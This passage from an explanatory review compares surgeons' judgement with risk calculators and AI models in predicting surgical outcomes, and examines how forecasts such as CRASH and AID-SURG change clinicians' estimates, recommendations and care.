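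The simplest explanation is that the Boston study was too small. The gain in SNAP-2 was only 0.02 over SORT, which a study with about 52 complications could hardly detect. It isn't certain that Boston found no gain. Yang and colleagues list it as a study in which combining helped, with an AUC of 0.86 when the estimates came from senior surgeons and 0.87 when they came from trainees, though the margins are wide and reach down to 0.79 and 0.77. Physician's Weekly adds that the combined model used only a subset of the clinical predictors, so the surgeons' answers may have made up for some of the missing ones. The American College of Surgeons quotes the study's senior author, Gabriel Brat, as concluding that the calculator's information predicts complications better than gut feeling does. The numbers support that, but they don't show that gut feeling adds nothing to the calculator's forecast.

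### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a surgeon's forecast and a model's are each typically off by 6 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by 4.2 points (6 divided by √2), because an overestimate by one often partly cancels an underestimate by the other. If both always make the same error, the average is still off by 6. If the surgeon is typically off by 12 points and the errors are unrelated, a plain average is off by 6.7, which is worse than using the model alone. Giving the model four times the surgeon's weight reduces this to 5.4. A regression estimates such weights from the data, which is why adding a poor forecaster's predictions to a fitted model usually does little harm.

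Yang and colleagues give figures for other studies that combined the two. The table sets them beside SNAP-2 and Boston.

| Surgery and outcome | Patients with clinicians' forecasts | AUC, clinicians | AUC, score or model | AUC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most inpatient surgery, death (SNAP-2) | 17,845 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| General surgery, complications (Boston) | 216 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
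| General, urological and vascular surgery, complications | 1,013 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Leg amputation, death | 537 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Torn aorta, death | 161 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

In the study of 1,013 patients, the researchers tuned the combined model on the same patients they used to test it, so its gain of 0.01 means little. The amputation study is more informative because it tested the combined SNAP-2 model on new patients. The consultants forecast 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred, SORT forecast 0.55 times as many, and the combined model came much closer, at 0.85. But the combined model ranked patients by risk slightly less accurately than the consultants did alone. The consultants' overestimate and SORT's underestimate offset each other in the total, but SORT was worse at ranking patients, so adding it made the consultants' ranking less accurate. A hospital would do well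 to use the combined figure when telling amputation patients their risk, but it might do as well to ask the consultant which patients to watch most closely.

In *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery*, a published model overestimated complications, and all three surgeons underestimated them. Averaging the model's and surgeons' forecasts would probably have come closer to the actual total. It might not have helped much with individual patients, though, because one surgeon's median forecast was 55% both for patients who had complications and for those who did not.

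Surgeons and computer models sometimes fail on the same patients. In *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians*, Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues (2026) studied survival after Gamma Knife treatment, which aims focused radiation at tumours that have spread to the brain. Their model was a network of linked probabilities whose structure an expert neurosurgeon had adjusted and four other physicians had checked. Six neurosurgeons who had not treated the patients forecast survival for the same test cases from the same standard information. They tended to predict too short a survival, while the network's errors leaned less in one direction. Both made large errors for patients who lived unexpectedly long.

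That overlap is partly a result of the design, since the network started from neurosurgeons' ideas about what matters. It may also be that nobody recorded the facts that distinguish the long survivors, in which case no way of weighing the existing data would identify them. Agreement between a surgeon and such a model is therefore weak evidence that their forecast is right.

### Newer models

Machine learning has not yet changed the comparison much. Yang and colleagues found only two studies of tools they classed as artificial intelligence, with conflicting results. POTTER, which uses decision trees to forecast deaths after emergency surgery, had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.84 for four surgeons who read descriptions of 150 patients. Its advantage in calibration was more striking. POTTER predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths, while the surgeons predicted more than twice as many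 as occurred. The other tool, AiTOR, ranked patients worse than a single surgeon (AUC 0.86 against 0.92), but on just 25 cases. In a 2025 study of 286 patients that the review also covers, a newly built model had an AUC of 0.84 for complications, against 0.71 for 11 surgeons, about the same gap as in Boston.

*Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues, 2026) looked back at 100 patients in Nottingham whose cancer was pressing on the spinal cord, and compared forecasts from spinal surgeons and a general chatbot. Whether to operate on such patients depends heavily on how long they are likely to live. Each forecast put survival at below six months, six to 12 months, or longer. The surgeons calculated the Tokuhashi score, an established points system, rather than giving their own opinion. ChatGPT-4.5, used in March 2025,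 made one forecast with that score and another from its reading of the medical literature.

| Source of forecast | Correct overall | Found among those who lived under 6 months | Found among those who lived over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists' judgement | 47% | 30% | 74% |
| Tokuhashi score, calculated by surgeons | 49% | 70% | 19% |
| Tokuhashi score, calculated by ChatGPT | 53% | 68% | 32% |
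| ChatGPT from the literature | 36% | 32% | 48% |

The overall differences could easily be due to chance. All four were also right less often than a prediction of early death for everyone would have been, since 56 of the 100 patients died within six months. The two columns on the right are more useful. The oncologists recognised most of the long survivors but missed most of the early deaths, and the Tokuhashi score did the reverse. Combining forecasts is worthwhile when their errors differ in this way, although Sharma and colleagues did not test a combination. The chatbot is also several generations old now, so we can infer little from its results about what current models could do with the same slides.

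In some fields, the older statistical tools predict outcomes no better than clinicians do. Up to a third of patients who have surgery for drug-resistant epilepsy go on having seizures, and teams of specialists predict with only moderate accuracy who will benefit. According to *Predicting seizure outcome after epilepsy surgery*, the existing risk scores do no better. Larger datasets may help, but large studies do not always compare their models with surgeons. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026), which covered 508,097 hospital encounters, compared its models with earlier versions instead.

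### Unequal information and missing patients

Hardly any of these comparisons gave every forecaster the same information. The carpal tunnel model had questionnaires that the surgeons had not seen, while the surgeons had examined the hand. The Nottingham oncologists probably knew how each cancer had responded to treatment and which drugs remained, while the surgeons and ChatGPT worked from a single slide. Surgeons given a written case instead of a patient cannot see how the patient looks and behaves, which is the information that might justify an override.

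Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A clinic deciding whether to buy a model should compare it with surgeons as they work now, without the questionnaires. But a test of whether surgeons reason badly should give them the same data as the model. Yang and colleagues mention two studies of surgeons' notes in which surgeons disagreed with a score mostly because they had considered different facts. This suggests that when a surgeon disagrees with a model, the first step should be to compare the information behind each forecast.

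Another limitation, which is harder to fix, is that nearly all the studies include only patients who had surgery. Dilaver and colleagues point out that patients managed without an operation make up a large part of surgeons' work, but the studies they reviewed have no data on them. This can make surgeons look less perceptive than they are. For example, a surgeon might see 100 patients and rate 20 as high risk, of whom ten would die after an operation, and 80 as ordinary risk, of whom four would die. Across all 100 patients, the surgeon's ratings would have an AUC of 0.80. If the surgeon refuses to operate on the 20 high-risk patients, the study includes only patients with the same rating, and the AUC falls to 0.50 even though the surgeon's judgement hasn't changed.

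The selection can also distort forecasts of benefit. Loos and colleagues note that surgeons who have already scheduled an operation may persuade themselves that it will help. Some of the hand surgeons also said they sometimes operate to prevent further nerve damage rather than to relieve symptoms. A model of symptom relief would count such an operation as a failure if the symptoms stayed the same, even if it prevented further damage.

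## How seeing a forecast changes a surgeon's estimate and recommendation

A surgeon who sees a calculator's risk estimate must judge how much weight to give it against their own opinion for each patient, whereas a regression can set those weights to best fit past data. The surgeon must then decide whether the new estimate changes their advice about operating. Researchers have mostly studied this with written cases. The main experiment is *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (Sacks and colleagues, 2016), a randomised trial of 779 surgeons.

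### Partway to the calculator

The surgeons read four cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. About half the surgeons, chosen at random, also saw the risk of surgery as estimated by the American College of Surgeons' calculator. All of them then estimated the chance of serious complications or death with and without an operation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend operating.

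| Case | Average estimate of surgical risk, no calculator | Average estimate, calculator shown | Calculator's figure | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenteric ischaemia (failing blood supply to the bowel) | 64.6% | 43.7% | 25% | 53% |
| Gastrointestinal bleed | 53.4% | 47.7% | 38% | 37% |
| Blocked small bowel | 17.5% | 13.6% | 14% | 111% |
| Appendicitis | 24.4% | 13.4% | 5% | 57% |

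Weight on advice is the shift a person makes divided by the shift needed to match the advice:

Weight on advice = (estimate after advice − estimate before) / (advice − estimate before).

A surgeon who starts at 60%, sees a forecast of 20% and settles on 40% has given the forecast a weight of 50%. The weight is 0% if the surgeon ignores the forecast and 100% if the surgeon copies it. For mesenteric ischaemia, the estimate shifted by 20.9 points (64.6 − 43.7) out of a possible 39.6, a weight of 53%. The weight for the blocked bowel is unreliable because the two groups started only 3.5 points from the calculator, so a small chance difference between them can push it past 100%.

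No surgeon in the trial gave an estimate both before and after seeing the calculator, so these weights describe a difference between two groups, not what any individual did. A group weight of 53% could mean that every surgeon moved about halfway to the calculator's figure, or that about half copied it and the rest ignored it. Some surgeons probably moved much further than others, judging by the spread of the estimates for mesenteric ischaemia. The standard deviation was 23.2 points without the calculator and 20.2 with it. It would have fallen to about 11 if everyone had moved 53% of the way, and risen to about 25 if 53% of surgeons had copied the figure and the rest had ignored it.

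Moving halfway is sensible if the surgeon's errors and the calculator's are about the same size and unrelated. The trial can't show whether they were, because its patients were hypothetical and had no outcomes to check against. Sacks and colleagues describe the estimates of surgeons who saw the calculator as more accurate, but they mean closer to the calculator's. Surgeons tend to overestimate the risk of death, so a downward correction may well have brought them nearer the truth. But in the Istanbul hospital, the calculator's pneumonia forecasts were about 3.5 times too low, and a surgeon who moved halfway towards them could easily have ended up further from the truth.

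### Checking the revised estimates against outcomes

Two smaller studies used real patients' records, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes. For the first, *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment*, Brennan, Puri and colleagues (2018) recruited 20 physicians from the surgical intensive care units of a Florida hospital. They were intensive care specialists, some with surgical training, and were not choosing whether to operate. Each read summaries of eight to ten past patients, drawn from a pool of 150, and estimated each patient's risk of six complications. The physicians then saw the algorithm's risk scores, with the facts that had contributed most to each score, and estimated the risks again.

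The physicians' first estimates had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.69, depending on the complication. The algorithm ranked patients better for all six complications, although the difference for cardiovascular complications could have been due to chance. After the physicians saw its scores, their AUCs rose by 2% to 5% for every complication except death within 30 days. They also sorted more patients into the right risk group, with a net improvement of 12.4% for acute kidney injury and 16% for a long stay in intensive care. Brennan and colleagues suggest that physicians are slower to reduce their estimates of the risk of death or a heart complication because missing one has serious consequences.

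These gains are modest, given how much better the algorithm performed. The only statistically significant rise in AUC was for cardiovascular complications, the one outcome on which the algorithm had no clear lead, so it is harder to credit the algorithm for the improvement. The study also had no group that estimated twice without seeing the scores, and a second look at a case may itself improve estimates.

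Only 75 of 900 comparisons showed a large disagreement, with the physician's and the algorithm's estimates at least 40 points apart and on opposite sides of the line between low and high risk. In most of the disagreements over patients who then avoided the complication, the physician had rated the risk high and the algorithm had rated it low. In this sample, then, when a physician felt strongly that the algorithm had missed a danger, the complication usually did not occur. However, the algorithm had the advantage of training on the same hospital's records, and the physicians could not examine the patients.

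The second study tested a much weaker model. For *Predicting Complications After Spinal Surgery*, Kingwell (2020) wrote 30 summaries of patients at The Ottawa Hospital and asked spinal surgeons and trainees to say whether each patient had a complication. Two weeks later they answered again with a machine-learning model's yes-or-no forecast beside each case. Fourteen people completed both rounds.

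| 14 participants, 30 patients | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Participants without the model | 49.1% (206 of 420) |
| Model alone | 53% (16 of 30) |
| Participants with the model | 54.8% (230 of 420) |

It is odd that advice scarcely better than a coin toss helped at all. Kingwell suggests that it prompted surgeons to reconsider their own reasoning. That's possible, but the evidence for any improvement is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.024 makes it seem. The test treats the 420 pairs of answers as independent, but they came from 14 people judging the same 30 patients. Five of the 14 also did better on the cases where the model was wrong, which following its advice can't explain. Some of the change must be the ordinary variation in people's answers when they answer hard questions twice.

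The participants' agreement with one another rose more clearly than their accuracy. It went from 0.22 to 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Sacks and colleagues also found that differences between surgeons narrowed. A shared forecast will tend to make surgeons' judgements more alike whether or not it is right, so greater consistency does not by itself show better judgement.

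The Ottawa answers also show that the weight participants give a forecast can vary greatly from one patient to the next. For an 82-year-old woman having a routine operation to relieve pressure on the nerves in her lower back, 29% of participants expected a complication without the model. When the model forecast one, 64% did, which is about half the possible increase. For a 61-year-old woman who took steroids and had a bleeding disorder, the model forecast no complication, but the share of participants who expected none rose only from one in 14 to two in 14. The model was right about both women. These are among the most extreme of the 30 cases, but they suggest that surgeons discount a forecast heavily when the patient has an alarming feature that doesn't seem to be reflected in it.

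Trainees gained the most from the model, while the median change among the five staff surgeons was zero. Kingwell added an explanation of the model's reasoning for five cases. This made no difference to accuracy, although 12 of the 14 participants said it was useful.

### Why willingness to operate stayed the same

Unlike those two studies, Sacks and colleagues asked surgeons what they would recommend. Average willingness to operate across the four cases was 3.7 out of 5 both with and without the calculator. In every case the calculator's risk figure was lower than the average unaided estimate, so surgeons who put the new figure into the decision rule and changed nothing else should have been more willing to operate in all four. The trial was large enough to detect such a shift unless it was small, since the margin of error would be only about 0.3 points even with the widest spread of answers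 that a five-point scale allows.

Surgeons' recommendations appear to be related to their estimates. In a companion analysis of the same four cases, *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), differences in perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in decisions to operate. Surgeons who saw more danger in not operating were 32.7 percentage points more likely to operate, and those who expected more benefit from surgery were 18.7 points more likely. These are correlations, however, and a surgeon who already wants to operate may adjust the estimates to fit.

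A more promising explanation for the unchanged recommendations is that surgeons who saw the calculator also gave lower estimates of the risk of *not* operating, for which it supplied no figure. Suppose a surgeon puts the risk at 65% with surgery and 85% without, then lowers these estimates to 44% and 64% after seeing the calculator. Surgery still reduces the risk by 20 points, so the decision rule leads to the same recommendation.

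Sacks and colleagues explain the pattern by the affect heuristic, in which a person's overall feeling about an option influences how they judge both its risks and its benefits. This fits only part of the result. If a low risk forecast made surgeons feel better about surgery, they should have expected more benefit from it and recommended it more strongly. The heuristic also does not clearly explain why not operating felt safer too. The explanation works better if the feeling is about the patient, who seems less ill after a reassuring forecast.

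But a surgeon could make that inference without relying on feelings. A surgeon who guessed 65% and sees 25% has some reason to think that the patient is fitter than the description suggested, or that the surgeon's own percentages tend to run high. Either would justify lowering both estimates. The trial can't distinguish a sensible inference from an emotional one, because both would produce the same numbers.

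Another possible explanation is that surgeons use fixed thresholds. A surgeon might operate on a dying bowel unless the risk of surgery exceeds 90%, since the alternative is so bad. A fall from 65% to 44% would then not change the recommendation. Thresholds would explain the steady recommendations but not the lower estimates of risk without surgery. Surgeons close to their threshold should also change their minds, and we would expect a fair number of them to be close because the cases were chosen for uncertainty about the right treatment.

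A surgeon may also decide before seeing the forecast. In *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, emergency surgeons described using calculators as leverage once they had a clear preference. One said that a surgeon who wanted to "stack the deck against surgery" could do so with a calculator. Others used the figures to confirm their own estimates or to show patients that an operation was less dangerous than they feared. A surgeon who works this way could sincerely revise a risk estimate without reconsidering the decision.

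### Adding the risk without surgery

If calculators fail to change surgeons' recommendations because they leave out the patient's prospects without surgery, adding those prospects should change the recommendations. An experiment with 333 American urologists comes close to testing this. Hung-Jui Tan of the University of North Carolina and colleagues wrote six cases of prostate, kidney and bladder cancer in which surgery was a reasonable but not obvious choice. They randomly assigned the urologists to see the case alone, with numerical risks, or with the risks in a visual display that practising urologists had helped to design. In an interview for UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior* (2023), Tan said the information covered life expectancy, cancer outcomes, complications and outcomes without treatment.

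*Visual and numeric risk information reduces variation in surgeon risk perception* (2023) also reports that both formats narrowed the spread of surgeons' estimates, most clearly for the risk of dying from something other than the cancer. But *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* reports no statistically significant difference in recommendations between the three groups in any of the cases. The share of urologists in favour of surgery ranged from 19.2% for the milder prostate cancer to 68.8% for bladder cancer that had grown into the muscle.

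So the missing figure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although with just over 100 urologists in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of about 13 percentage points. Forecasts that pull high and low estimates towards the middle may also leave the average recommendation unchanged, if as many surgeons become more inclined to recommend surgery as become less inclined.

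The information did affect preoperative care. In some cases, the groups of urologists differed in how often they chose extra care or a heart or lung assessment before an operation. These choices are easier to change than the decision to operate. A urologist who learns that a patient's risk is higher than expected can order a heart assessment and still plan to operate, so the patient may benefit even if the number of recommendations for surgery stays the same.

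Tan takes the result as a sign of how intuitive the decision is. In a follow-up, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, the team examined surgeons' "gist", meaning a rough overall impression such as "this operation is risky". On this account, a surgeon can accept that a risk is 15% and not 25% but still consider both "risky", and will base the recommendation on that impression. The surgeon is applying something like a threshold, but may not be able to say where it lies.

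### Forecasts that did change the advice

Neurosurgeons have responded differently to forecasts for severe head injuries. Williamson, Ryser and colleagues (2020), in *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury*, gave 139 neurosurgeons at a conference two written cases, each describing a patient with a large clot pressing on the brain. About half of the surgeons also saw forecasts from CRASH, a calculator for head injuries. For both patients, CRASH gave a 93% risk of a poor outcome (death, a vegetative state or severe disability) at six months.

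| | Advised against surgery, no forecast | Advised against surgery, forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 77, deep coma, pupils reacting to light | 13% (9 of 68) | 30% (21 of 70) |
| Patient aged 60, deeper coma, pupils fixed and wide | 37% (25 of 67) | 45% (31 of 69) |

For the older patient, seeing the forecast more than doubled the share of participants who advised against surgery. The number who recommended comfort care alone, without life-sustaining treatment, rose from two to nine. For the younger patient, the difference could have been due to chance, but the study had fewer than the planned 200 participants and could have missed a real effect.

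The surgeons' unaided estimates may explain why the two cases differed. Surgeons estimated the chance that the patient would be able to communicate and manage daily activities at six months. For the 77-year-old, the median estimate was 30% without the forecast and 20% with it, while CRASH implied roughly 7%. For the 60-year-old with fixed pupils, the median was already 10% without the forecast, so the CRASH forecast added little to what those surgeons already believed.

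Williamson and colleagues suggest that the forecast worked partly by making surgeons more pessimistic about recovery, but their figures support a fairly small role for this. Each percentage-point drop in the expected chance of recovery was associated with about 3% higher odds of advising against surgery, so a ten-point drop would raise the odds by roughly 36%. Seeing the forecast nearly tripled the odds, so most of its effect seems to have come about in some other way. Perhaps a printed figure of 93% made it easier for some surgeons to give advice they had been reluctant to give on their own judgement.

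An earlier Australian study, *Access to Reliable Information about Long-Term Prognosis Influences Clinical Opinion* (Honeybul, Ho and O'Hanlon, 2012), found larger shifts. The researchers showed 500 healthcare workers three cases of severe head injury and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they favoured removing part of the skull to relieve the pressure. The participants rated each case again after seeing the CRASH forecasts and the actual results of similar patients who had had the operation.

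| Forecast risk of a poor outcome | Support for surgery before | Support for surgery after |
|---|---|---|
| 72.4% | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 86.5% | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 94.4% | 4.3 | 1.9 |

These ratings are for a patient whose relatives were not available. When relatives insisted on treatment, the first figure rose only from 7.1 to 7.5, so the forecast influenced the ratings much more than the family did. But only 20 of the 500 participants were neurosurgeons. Participants also answered the same questions before and after seeing the forecasts in a single seminar, so they could easily have guessed what change the researchers expected. The randomised comparison by Williamson and colleagues is better evidence, and it showed a smaller effect.

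Several things could explain why CRASH changed recommendations when the American College of Surgeons' calculator did not. CRASH forecasts how the patient will fare months later, which is close to the reason for operating, whereas a forecast of complications concerns the harm surgery may do. The CRASH forecast was also bad news, while the calculator's forecasts in the Sacks trial were good news. Finally, CRASH's forecast of 93% is extreme enough to cross a threshold. Williamson and colleagues cite a survey in which neurosurgeons said they would consider withholding aggressive treatment once the chance of certain poor outcomes reached 80%. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matters.

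A change of advice is not necessarily an improvement. CRASH gives one prognosis for the patient, not separate ones with and without surgery, so it can't be used to estimate how much an operation would help. The surgeons who turned against operating may have judged the likely gain too small to justify the survivors' disability, or they may have taken a poor prognosis to mean that surgery would be useless.

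Participants in these experiments all gave their recommendations on a form, with no patient present to ask questions or object. A study of real consultations began in April 2025. According to the trial listing site WhichTrial, researchers at the University of North Carolina plan to record up to 20 urologists talking to patients with newly diagnosed prostate or kidney cancer, in 100 visits before the urologists receive a visual risk tool and 100 after. The researchers will code how strongly each urologist recommends surgery, and expect to finish in June 2027. The study does not assign urologists at random, so a change between the two periods could have causes other than the tool.

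## What happened when hospitals gave clinicians forecasts

Some hospitals have given computer forecasts to clinicians treating real patients, unlike questionnaire studies, which don't affect anyone's treatment. Clinicians who saw a very poor forecast for a patient with a severe head injury tended to give less treatment. In a Danish programme for bowel cancer, patients with poor forecasts received extra care.

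This difference affects how much harm a wrong forecast can do. A head-injured patient whose forecast is falsely poor may lose treatment that would have worked. A cancer patient with a falsely poor forecast does some unnecessary exercise and waits a few weeks longer for surgery. The cancer patient is in more danger from a falsely good forecast, because it means missing the extra care.

### Less intensive care for the worst forecasts

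A 1986 survey asked 59 neurosurgeons for their views on predicting outcome after severe head injury, but doctors' opinions are a poor guide to how they treat patients. In *Does prediction of outcome alter patient management?*, Murray and colleagues (1993) studied the treatment of 1,025 patients with severe head injuries in four British units over three phases: before the units had computer forecasts, while they had them, and afterwards.

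When clinicians had the forecasts, they used intensive care measures 39% less among patients with the worst outlook and more among those with a good one. The 39% is a relative fall, so if 50 of 100 patients with very poor forecasts had received a given measure before, about 30 would have received it with the forecasts. Clinicians continued to treat these patients, and many still received every measure.

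Murray and colleagues detected no change in overall outcome, but their study was too small to show that the care clinicians gave up had been useless. If the three phases were equal in size and about half the patients did badly, a difference of up to seven percentage points between two phases could have been due to chance. Harm to the patients with the worst forecasts would have been even harder to detect. If those patients made up a fifth of the total and the cutbacks raised their death rate by 10 points, the overall death rate would have risen by only two points, and better care for the patients with good forecasts might have offset that rise.

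The evidence that forecasts changed treatment is stronger. Researchers can run a model on patients whose doctors never saw its results, so they can compare patients with equally bad forecasts across the phases. A new head of department or a fashion for gentler treatment could change care at the same time as the forecasts arrive, but a change that fades in the third phase, when the forecasts stop, is harder to attribute to either. If the change persisted, its cause would be unclear, because clinicians might have learned from the forecasts and kept applying the lesson.

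Randomising individual patients would not have solved this problem entirely, because the same doctors would have treated patients with and without forecasts. What they learned from one patient could have influenced how they treated the next.

Doctors wanted help with prognosis. *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury* (MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators, 2008) cites a 2005 survey in which 80% of doctors considered an accurate prognosis important when choosing specific treatments for head injury, and a similar share considered it important when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Only a third thought their own prognoses were accurate.

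### How CRASH calculates a poor outcome

The collaborators built their calculator from a trial of steroid treatment that enrolled 10,008 adults within eight hours of a head injury. The calculator forecasts death within 14 days, and death or severe disability at six months. The basic version uses age, the Glasgow coma score, whether the pupils react to light, and whether the patient has a major injury elsewhere in the body. A fuller version adds findings from a CT scan.

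Like the American College of Surgeons' first calculator, CRASH is a logistic regression, so each fact about the patient multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by a fixed amount. The odds are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of avoiding it. In the basic six-month model for low- and middle-income countries, each point lost on the coma score multiplies the odds by 1.42, and each decade of age after 40 multiplies them by 1.70. The collaborators give the example of a 26-year-old in Argentina with a risk of 23.9%. The other rows below apply their published weights to the same patient.

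| Patient with no major injury elsewhere | Risk of death or severe disability at six months |
|---|---|
| Aged 26, coma score 11, one pupil reacting | 23.9% |
| Aged 26, coma score 8, one pupil reacting | 47% |
| Aged 26, coma score 8, neither pupil reacting | 67% |
| Aged 60, coma score 8, neither pupil reacting | 85% |

For the second row, the starting odds are 0.239 / 0.761 = 0.314. Multiplying by 1.42 three times gives odds of 0.90, or a probability of 47%.

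The collaborators tested the six-month forecasts on 8,509 patients from other studies. Both versions had an AUC of 0.77, down from over 0.80 in the original data, and the fuller version was much better calibrated than the basic one. All these patients came from high-income countries, so the test did not cover low- and middle-income countries, where three-quarters of the original patients had been injured.

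Among patients with a coma score of 4, 60% died within 14 days, but only 51% of those with the lowest possible score, 3, did. The collaborators suspect that hospitals record sedated patients as a 3. The model assumes that risk keeps rising as the score falls, so it may be too pessimistic about a patient who scores 3 because of drugs rather than the injury.

### When is opening the skull futile?

In Western Australia, the team that ran the earlier seminar study of healthcare workers used CRASH to examine decompressive craniectomy, the same skull-opening operation. The operation can save a patient whose brain pressure is out of control, but it can't repair the original injury.

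*Futility and neurotrauma* (Honeybul, Ho and colleagues, 2012) describes a young man who fell from a first-floor balcony while drunk. His coma score was 3, one pupil did not react, and the pressure in his skull kept rising despite every other treatment. The intensive care doctors wanted surgery because he would probably die without it, but the neurosurgeons expected him to be severely disabled if he survived. His parents asked for the operation, which brought the pressure under control. Eighteen months later he used a wheelchair, was fed through a tube, and could answer simple yes-or-no questions. His father said that he would never have wanted this and that nobody had warned the family it could happen, though the clinicians thought they had.

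Both groups of doctors were right about what would happen. They disagreed because one was forecasting survival and the other independence.

The CRASH calculator gave him a 92.5% risk of a poor outcome. Nobody showed the parents this figure, so the case is not an override. Honeybul and colleagues ask whether the parents would have consented if they had seen it, which we can't know. The forecast also looks more decisive than it was because we already know the outcome. If the calculator is well calibrated, about one in 13 patients with the same forecast would be living independently six months later, and their parents would presumably be glad they had agreed.

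A more informative comparison matched CRASH's forecasts for 137 patients who had the operation against their long-term outcomes. Perth is isolated and a single neurosurgical service covers the whole state, so the researchers could follow an entire population instead of the patients of one enthusiastic hospital. Most survivors with a forecast like the young man's remained severely disabled or in a vegetative state. According to Honeybul and colleagues, severe disability becomes the most likely result for a survivor once the forecast exceeds about 80%.

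That conclusion depended on the follow-up, because CRASH combines death and severe disability in one figure. Among the 10,008 patients in the original trial, about two-thirds of the poor outcomes were deaths. If 80 of 100 patients have a poor outcome and 70 of those die, ten of the 30 survivors are severely disabled. If 30 die instead, 50 of the 70 survivors are severely disabled. The forecast is 80% in both cases, but a family afraid of disability would see the two cases very differently.

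The operation affects this balance. In RESCUEicp, a randomised trial that Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2016, 27% of patients assigned to decompressive craniectomy had died after six months, against 49% of those assigned to medical treatment. But about 27% of both groups could live independently, which is a good outcome by CRASH's definition. The extra survivors were vegetative or severely disabled. By that definition the operation had almost no benefit, although it prevented more than two deaths for every ten patients.

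Honeybul and colleagues consider an operation futile if its likely result is one that the particular patient would find unacceptable. They call the chance of such a result the "risk of unacceptable badness", and they don't propose a cut-off at which surgeons should refuse to operate. CRASH doesn't forecast what would happen without surgery, but this is less of a problem here than in most decisions, because the judgement doesn't need that forecast if death without surgery is nearly certain.

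Even so, the less likely results also matter. Suppose a patient will die without surgery. Surgery offers a 7.5% chance of independent life and a 45% chance of severe disability, and otherwise the patient still dies. If death has a value of 0, independent life 1 and severe disability −d, surgery is worthwhile when 0.075 is greater than 0.45 × d, that is, when d is below about 0.17. It is therefore worthwhile for someone who regards severe disability as only slightly worse than death, but not for someone who regards it as much worse. If the chance of independence were 20%, the limit would rise to 0.44.

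It is hard to find out what d is for an unconscious patient. Honeybul and colleagues describe a survey of Western Australian anaesthetists in which the forecasts and the long-term results strongly influenced whether participants would accept the operation for themselves. At a forecast of 94.4%, participants felt strongly that surviving with severe disability would be unacceptable. But healthy people may be wrong about how they would feel after becoming disabled. Honeybul and colleagues acknowledge that patients may adapt to a life they would once have called intolerable, and that some religions and cultures hold life sacred in any condition.

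The 137 results have limits too. Surgeons chose whom to operate on, so the results leave out patients they considered hopeless. Some of the deaths may have followed decisions to stop treatment, which would make a forecast of a poor outcome partly self-fulfilling. A family can learn from the study roughly what happened to people like their son who had the operation, but not how many would have recovered without it.

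Patients with similar forecasts can still differ, as an earlier report illustrates. In *Decompressive craniectomy for neurotrauma*, Honeybul, Ho and colleagues (2010) selected three patients with similar CRASH forecasts who all had the operation. One recovered uneventfully and two had serious complications. This is not evidence against the calculator, because even with perfect calibration, three patients who each had a 70% risk would all have the same result only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). The cases do illustrate that CRASH cannot account for later surgical complications, because it uses facts from the patient's arrival.

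### More care for high-risk patients in Denmark

Surgeons at Zealand University Hospital in Køge used forecasts from a program called AID-SURG to decide how much support each patient should have around an operation. AID-SURG predicts the risk of death within a year of planned surgery for bowel cancer. Rosen and colleagues (2025) developed the model from registry data on 18,403 patients, validated it in 806 others and then used it for 194. Clinch and Ebbesen's master's thesis (2023), *Exploring Colorectal Cancer Surgeons Experience of Their Interactions*, which is based on fieldwork at the hospital, gives the thresholds for the program's four risk groups.

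| Risk group | Forecast risk of death within a year |
|---|---|
| A | Below 1% |
| B | 1–5% |
| C | 5–15% |
| D | Above 15% |

Each group had a bundle of care, which was more intensive for groups at higher risk. According to Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, 19.1% of patients in the new programme had severe complications, compared with 28.0% of those given standard care. Medical complications fell from 37.3% to 23.7%, and fewer patients had to return to hospital.

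At the old rates, about 54 of the 194 patients would have had severe complications, but 37 did. Luck would typically move the rate in a group this size by about five or six percentage points either way, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain a fall of nine. The cause is much less clear because, as Nikitaras and colleagues point out, the programme introduced the forecasts and the standard bundles together, without randomisation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, another 2026 review, makes the same criticism. Perhaps the patients would have done just as well if a surgeon had sorted them into the four groups by judgement alone.

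An informal exercise with a handful of patients suggests that surgeons could do much of the program's sorting themselves. Clinch and Ebbesen watched surgeons prepare cases on three occasions and asked them to guess each patient's group before the program's result was known. The guesses often matched the program's result, and when they didn't, the forecast tended to be close to the line between two groups. For example, one surgeon put a patient with an early tumour and no other illnesses in group A, but the forecast was 1.18%, just inside group B.

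The mix of patients may also have changed. The program's intended use excludes deciding whether to operate, but one surgeon told Clinch and Ebbesen that the department was now operating on some patients over 80 whom it would once have ruled out. If the patients having surgery were frailer, more complications would be expected, and the comparison would understate the benefit. But Clinch and Ebbesen also saw the hospital's multidisciplinary team meeting, where surgeons and other specialists agree a treatment plan for each patient, move some patients from surgery to other treatment. Removing the frailest patients would make the results look better even if the program helped nobody. A before-and-after study needs to adjust for both changes, but can adjust only for what the hospital recorded.

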